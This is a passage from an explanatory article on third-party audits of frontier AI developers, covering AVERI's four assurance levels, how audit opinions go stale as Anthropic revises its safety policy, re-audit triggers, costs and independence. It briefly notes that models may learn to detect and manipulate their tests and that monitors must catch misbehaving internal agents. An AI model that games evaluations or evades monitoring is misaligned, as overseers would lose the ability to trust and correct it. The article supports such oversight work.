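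AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says that these donors are not executives and that no single donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models.

Some of the proposal's other authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if audits became common. They also have more experience than most people in examining AI developers from the inside.

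### The four levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. For example, an auditor might approve a well-controlled public product while staff use a riskier model internally. A company might keep the same model but loosen a filter or give the model a new tool. Components that are safe on their own may be dangerous together. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can run it without any of the public product's protections.

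| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' label | Limited assurance | Moderate assurance | High assurance | Very high assurance |
| Scope | One AI system and the decisions about it | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | All the company's activities | All activities, with checks for deliberate deception |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months at least | Several years | Continuous |
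| Access | Several versions of the model, some internal documents, a few key staff | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, power to examine anything | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and facilities at short notice |
| What the auditor takes on trust | Most of what the company states | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |
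| Example of a conclusion | In three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule for this model | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
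| Authors' estimate of when feasible | Now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor could find an obvious gap between a company's policies and its documents, but would probably miss a gap between the documents and what staff do. An AAL-2 auditor should find carelessness, selective use of good test results and ignored rules, at least in the areas it samples. It would probably miss a secret training run.

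Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic met some of the conditions for AAL-2, since it lasted 11 weeks and drew on internal data and staff interviews. But it covered only the speed of Anthropic's progress, not its safety practices in general.

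The two higher levels need methods that do not yet work at the scale of a frontier developer. The auditor has to know that the company has left out nothing important, which is much harder than checking the information it provides. One approach is to account for all the company's computing power, so that a hidden training run would leave a gap in the totals. Another is to pay whistleblowers who report omissions.

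The auditor also has to check secrets without exposing them. A company could use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but this still takes too much computation for routine use. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have helped test a system for confidential evaluations, but only on small models outside commercial use. The 2027 dates were based on the assumption that significant investment in such methods would begin soon.

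Bodkin and colleagues called this the broadest audit scope they knew of, but pointed out that nobody had proposed auditing whether a developer's staff understand their own work.

### Why the levels do not match the accountants' levels

AAL-1 has the same name as the accountants' limited assurance, and its example conclusion has the same negative form. The higher AALs don't correspond to reasonable assurance, however, because the two scales measure different things. Accountants settle the subject and criteria first, then limit the risk of reaching the wrong conclusion, whereas scope, access, suspicion and confidence all increase together from one AAL to the next.

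In the hypothetical Illinois audit, an auditor who checked only whether the officer had approved the 14 releases could give reasonable assurance on that point within a few weeks, without the wider access AAL-2 requires. Another auditor could spend six months on an AAL-2 audit and still have only enough evidence for limited assurance that the company's safety culture was sound.

The scales also treat dishonesty differently. Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement can be intentional or unintentional, so an accountant giving reasonable assurance cannot assume the company is honest. An AAL-2 auditor, by contrast, assumes the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-4 goes beyond anything in ordinary accounting. Brundage and colleagues based it on arms control, where countries check the conduct of rivals they do not trust. The researchers hope it could one day support an agreement between the United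 States and China.

An audit report could therefore usefully state both an AAL, to describe the breadth and depth of the work, and one of the accountants' levels for each conclusion. Neither level rates the company's safety, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that its safeguards are poor.

### How quickly an opinion ages

If an auditor examines a developer's safety management over calendar year 2025 and publishes its report on 31 March 2026, the evidence is 3 to 15 months old at publication. When the next report replaces it a year later, that evidence is 15 to 27 months old. Illinois will also require annual audits.

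Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company is a good test case for this imaginary audit. The table ends on 8 July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

| Date in 2026 | Change at Anthropic | Kind of change | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Risk report on a new model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Model | Before publication |
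| 24 February | Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that introduced safety roadmaps and regular risk reports | Criteria and process | Before publication |
| 24 March | Updated policy on reporting breaches, released internally in February | Process | Before publication |
| 2 April | Version 3.1, with a clearer threshold for AI that automates AI research | Criteria | After publication |
| 29 April | Version 3.2, with new rules on external review | Criteria and process | After publication |
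| 26 May | Version 3.3, with a revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Criteria and process | After publication |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 | Criteria | After publication |

The audit would cover none of these seven changes. Five weeks before the report came out, Anthropic had already replaced every version of the policy that applied in 2025, and it issued four more versions in the 99 days after publication. The actual number of changes is higher than seven, because Anthropic released several other major models after the February rewrite.

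If an audit covered calendar year 2026 and was published in March 2027, all seven changes would fall within its period, but a reader might not know which of them the auditor had examined. At least six versions of the policy applied during the year, and versions 3.0 to 3.3 lasted 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. If the auditor concluded only that Anthropic had complied with its policy, the reader could not tell which version the auditor had used to judge each model. Even an auditor who started a three-month AAL-2 audit on 1 April would have seen three new versions before finishing.

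Anthropic publishes most of these revisions with the changes marked, so a diligent reader could work out which changes the audit opinion does not cover. Changes to filters, monitoring or internal models are much harder for an outsider to notice.

### Changes in the model, the process and the criteria

A new model can make old test results useless even if the company's procedures stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how quickly this happens with bias by repeating an audit over 13 months. The study asked language models from five providers to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university.

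Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available to the study under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly. The other models' successors also favoured these founders, by differing amounts. The general finding therefore still held, but the original measurements were out of date. Facchini was studying bias, not catastrophic risk, and had to work from outside the companies, whereas an auditor inside a developer could ask what had changed.

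When a company changes its process, evidence about the old process no longer shows what staff do. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. An auditor who had examined in March how Anthropic chose its reviewers would have to check again in May whether it was following the new rule.

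A change in criteria can turn a failure into a pass without any change in conduct. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Its reason was sensible: to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. But an auditor would have had to report the delay as a breach under the old interval and not under the new one.

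Even a clarification can affect an auditor's conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that its February threshold for AI "doubling the rate of progress" could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. In April it clarified that it meant two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if a year of normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, meeting the threshold would take an 81-fold increase in one year. Researchers could become twice as productive without achieving that, so two auditors could have applied the February text to the same model and reached opposite conclusions.

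These differences determine which evidence an auditor can reuse.

| Control | What can carry over to a new model | What needs a fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| An officer's approval before release | Evidence that the approval process works | Whether the officer approved this release |
| Limits on who can copy model weights | Evidence about the security system | Whether the new model is stored under the same limits |
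| Incident reporting | Evidence that staff report and fix problems | Whether staff can recognise new kinds of incident |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Evidence that staff run the required tests | The results, and whether the tests are still hard enough |
| Filters against harmful requests | Evidence that staff maintain the filters | Whether attackers can get past them with the new model |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Evidence of how much activity the system covers | Whether it detects misbehaviour by the new model |

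Controls that depend mainly on people and computer security carry over best to a new model. Controls that depend on how a model behaves need fresh tests, and a more capable model may also defeat the old tests. Anthropic expects that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

A developer can avoid some repetition by grouping similar models. Anthropic suggests that a developer could submit one risk analysis for a broad category of models, and Facchini also favours auditing classes of models. This seems reasonable for minor variants, but a model that is clearly more capable than the rest of its group should have its own tests.

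### Ways to keep an opinion current

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it is likely to change. Auditors would review governance and security once or twice a year, and examine training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur. Automated systems would continuously monitor things that can change within a day, such as filter settings. If a change undermined the basis for a certificate, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed it.

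Continuous monitoring would reduce the delay most, but much of the technology is unproven. Auditors may be able to detect changes to a model's weights from its answers, but researchers have done little work on detecting a new filter or new standing instructions. Someone also has to decide whether each change matters, and people don't agree on how large a change should require a new audit.

Companies could instead agree in advance which events trigger a re-audit. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends copying DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools. Under DO-330, certain changes cancel a tool's approval unless the applicant shows that the approval is still valid. An AI governance document would list the events that end its validity, set a date by which it expires even if none of them occurs, and name the person responsible for starting the review.

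This usefully puts the burden of proof on the company. But the company will often be the first to know of an event, and may consider an update too minor to report. To check this, the auditor would need an automatic record of every version in use. The re-audits would also have to vary in scope, since a full audit after each change in Anthropic's table would have meant seven full audits in five months. April's clarification needed only a check of past decisions that relied on the old wording, whereas a major new model needs new capability tests.

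An expiry date is simpler but cruder. The imaginary 2025 opinion would have expired on the day the auditor published it if it had been valid for 90 days after the audit period, and would have outlasted all seven changes if it had been valid for a year. New York City already accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year. Facchini found that the providers studied promised at most six months' notice before retiring a model, so an employer could still be relying on an audit of a retired model.

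Auditors could start limiting their opinions to named versions immediately and at little cost. The report would list the models, safety framework versions and dates it covered, so readers could see that it did not apply to later releases. A model's name may not be enough to identify the version, because a provider can change how the model works without renaming it. Facchini therefore wants every model response to identify the exact version that produced it.

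An audit opinion on a named version gives no assurance about anything newer, which is a serious drawback for someone deciding whether to trust this month's model. The most practical combination would be a yearly opinion on the controls that change more slowly and a short, dated statement on each major release.

### Objections and the authors' replies

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They think automation could reduce these costs over time, although spending more on computing power for audits might cancel out the saving. They also suggest the lower levels may be enough where a mistake would be less serious. The companies that Illinois covers could afford the fees, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of their yearly revenue.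 Staff time and delayed releases might cost them more than the fees.

Giving outsiders deep access also creates a security risk. Under the proposal, auditors could work on the company's premises or devices, and the most sensitive information could be divided among several of them. Other industries use similar precautions, for example when one company examines another before buying it. But if each auditor sees only part of the evidence, it is harder for anyone to judge the company as a whole, which is the proposal's main purpose.

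There are also too few qualified auditors. The authors propose training academic researchers, setting up an accreditation programme and letting a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations. They would also relax some independence requirements. In other fields, auditors usually treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence, but the authors think this limit may have to be higher for frontier AI because there are so few clients. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, but might let specialists who own shares take part if they disclose it. These compromises may be necessary, but they would weaken independence while the profession is still establishing its reputation.

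Another objection is that auditors depend on data from the company they are judging. The authors reply that auditors can repeat the company's tests, choose records at random, compare its public and private documents, and draw unfavourable conclusions if it refuses access without a good reason. These methods should work well against carelessness and selective reporting but are much weaker against organised deception, which the authors acknowledge AAL-1 and AAL-2 would probably not detect.

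Finally, an audit may create false confidence. The paper points out that the public often expects a financial audit to rule out fraud, although auditors promise much less. It recommends that every AI audit report state its scope, exclusions and assurance level, and it proposes an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. These measures would help readers who study the report. But a company could still advertise "AAL-2", as some now advertise ISO certificates, and many customers would not know that AAL-2 auditors assume the company is not deceiving them.

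### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, described a more limited role for outsiders five months before AVERI's proposal. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessment as a complement to a company's own safety work and does not cover broader AI auditing or compliance with regulations. Assessors might confirm the company's results, test its models by other methods, or supply expertise it lacks.

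The developer would decide when to bring in assessors and how thorough their assessment should be. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights. At AAL-3, by contrast, the auditor could examine any system or decision.

The Forum has good practical reasons for caution. Repeating a company's tests takes time and computing power, and a model may give different answers to the same question. Few people have both skill in testing models and knowledge of fields such as biological weapons. The Forum also accepts that a document review covers only one point in time and may not reflect how a system works in practice.

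A narrow assessment can still be very useful, and much quicker than an audit of the whole company. For example, an outside biologist might discover that a test for weapons-related ability measures only general knowledge of microbiology, and the company could correct the test before releasing the model. But a biologist hired only to review that test would have no reason to check whether staff were already using a different, untested model internally.
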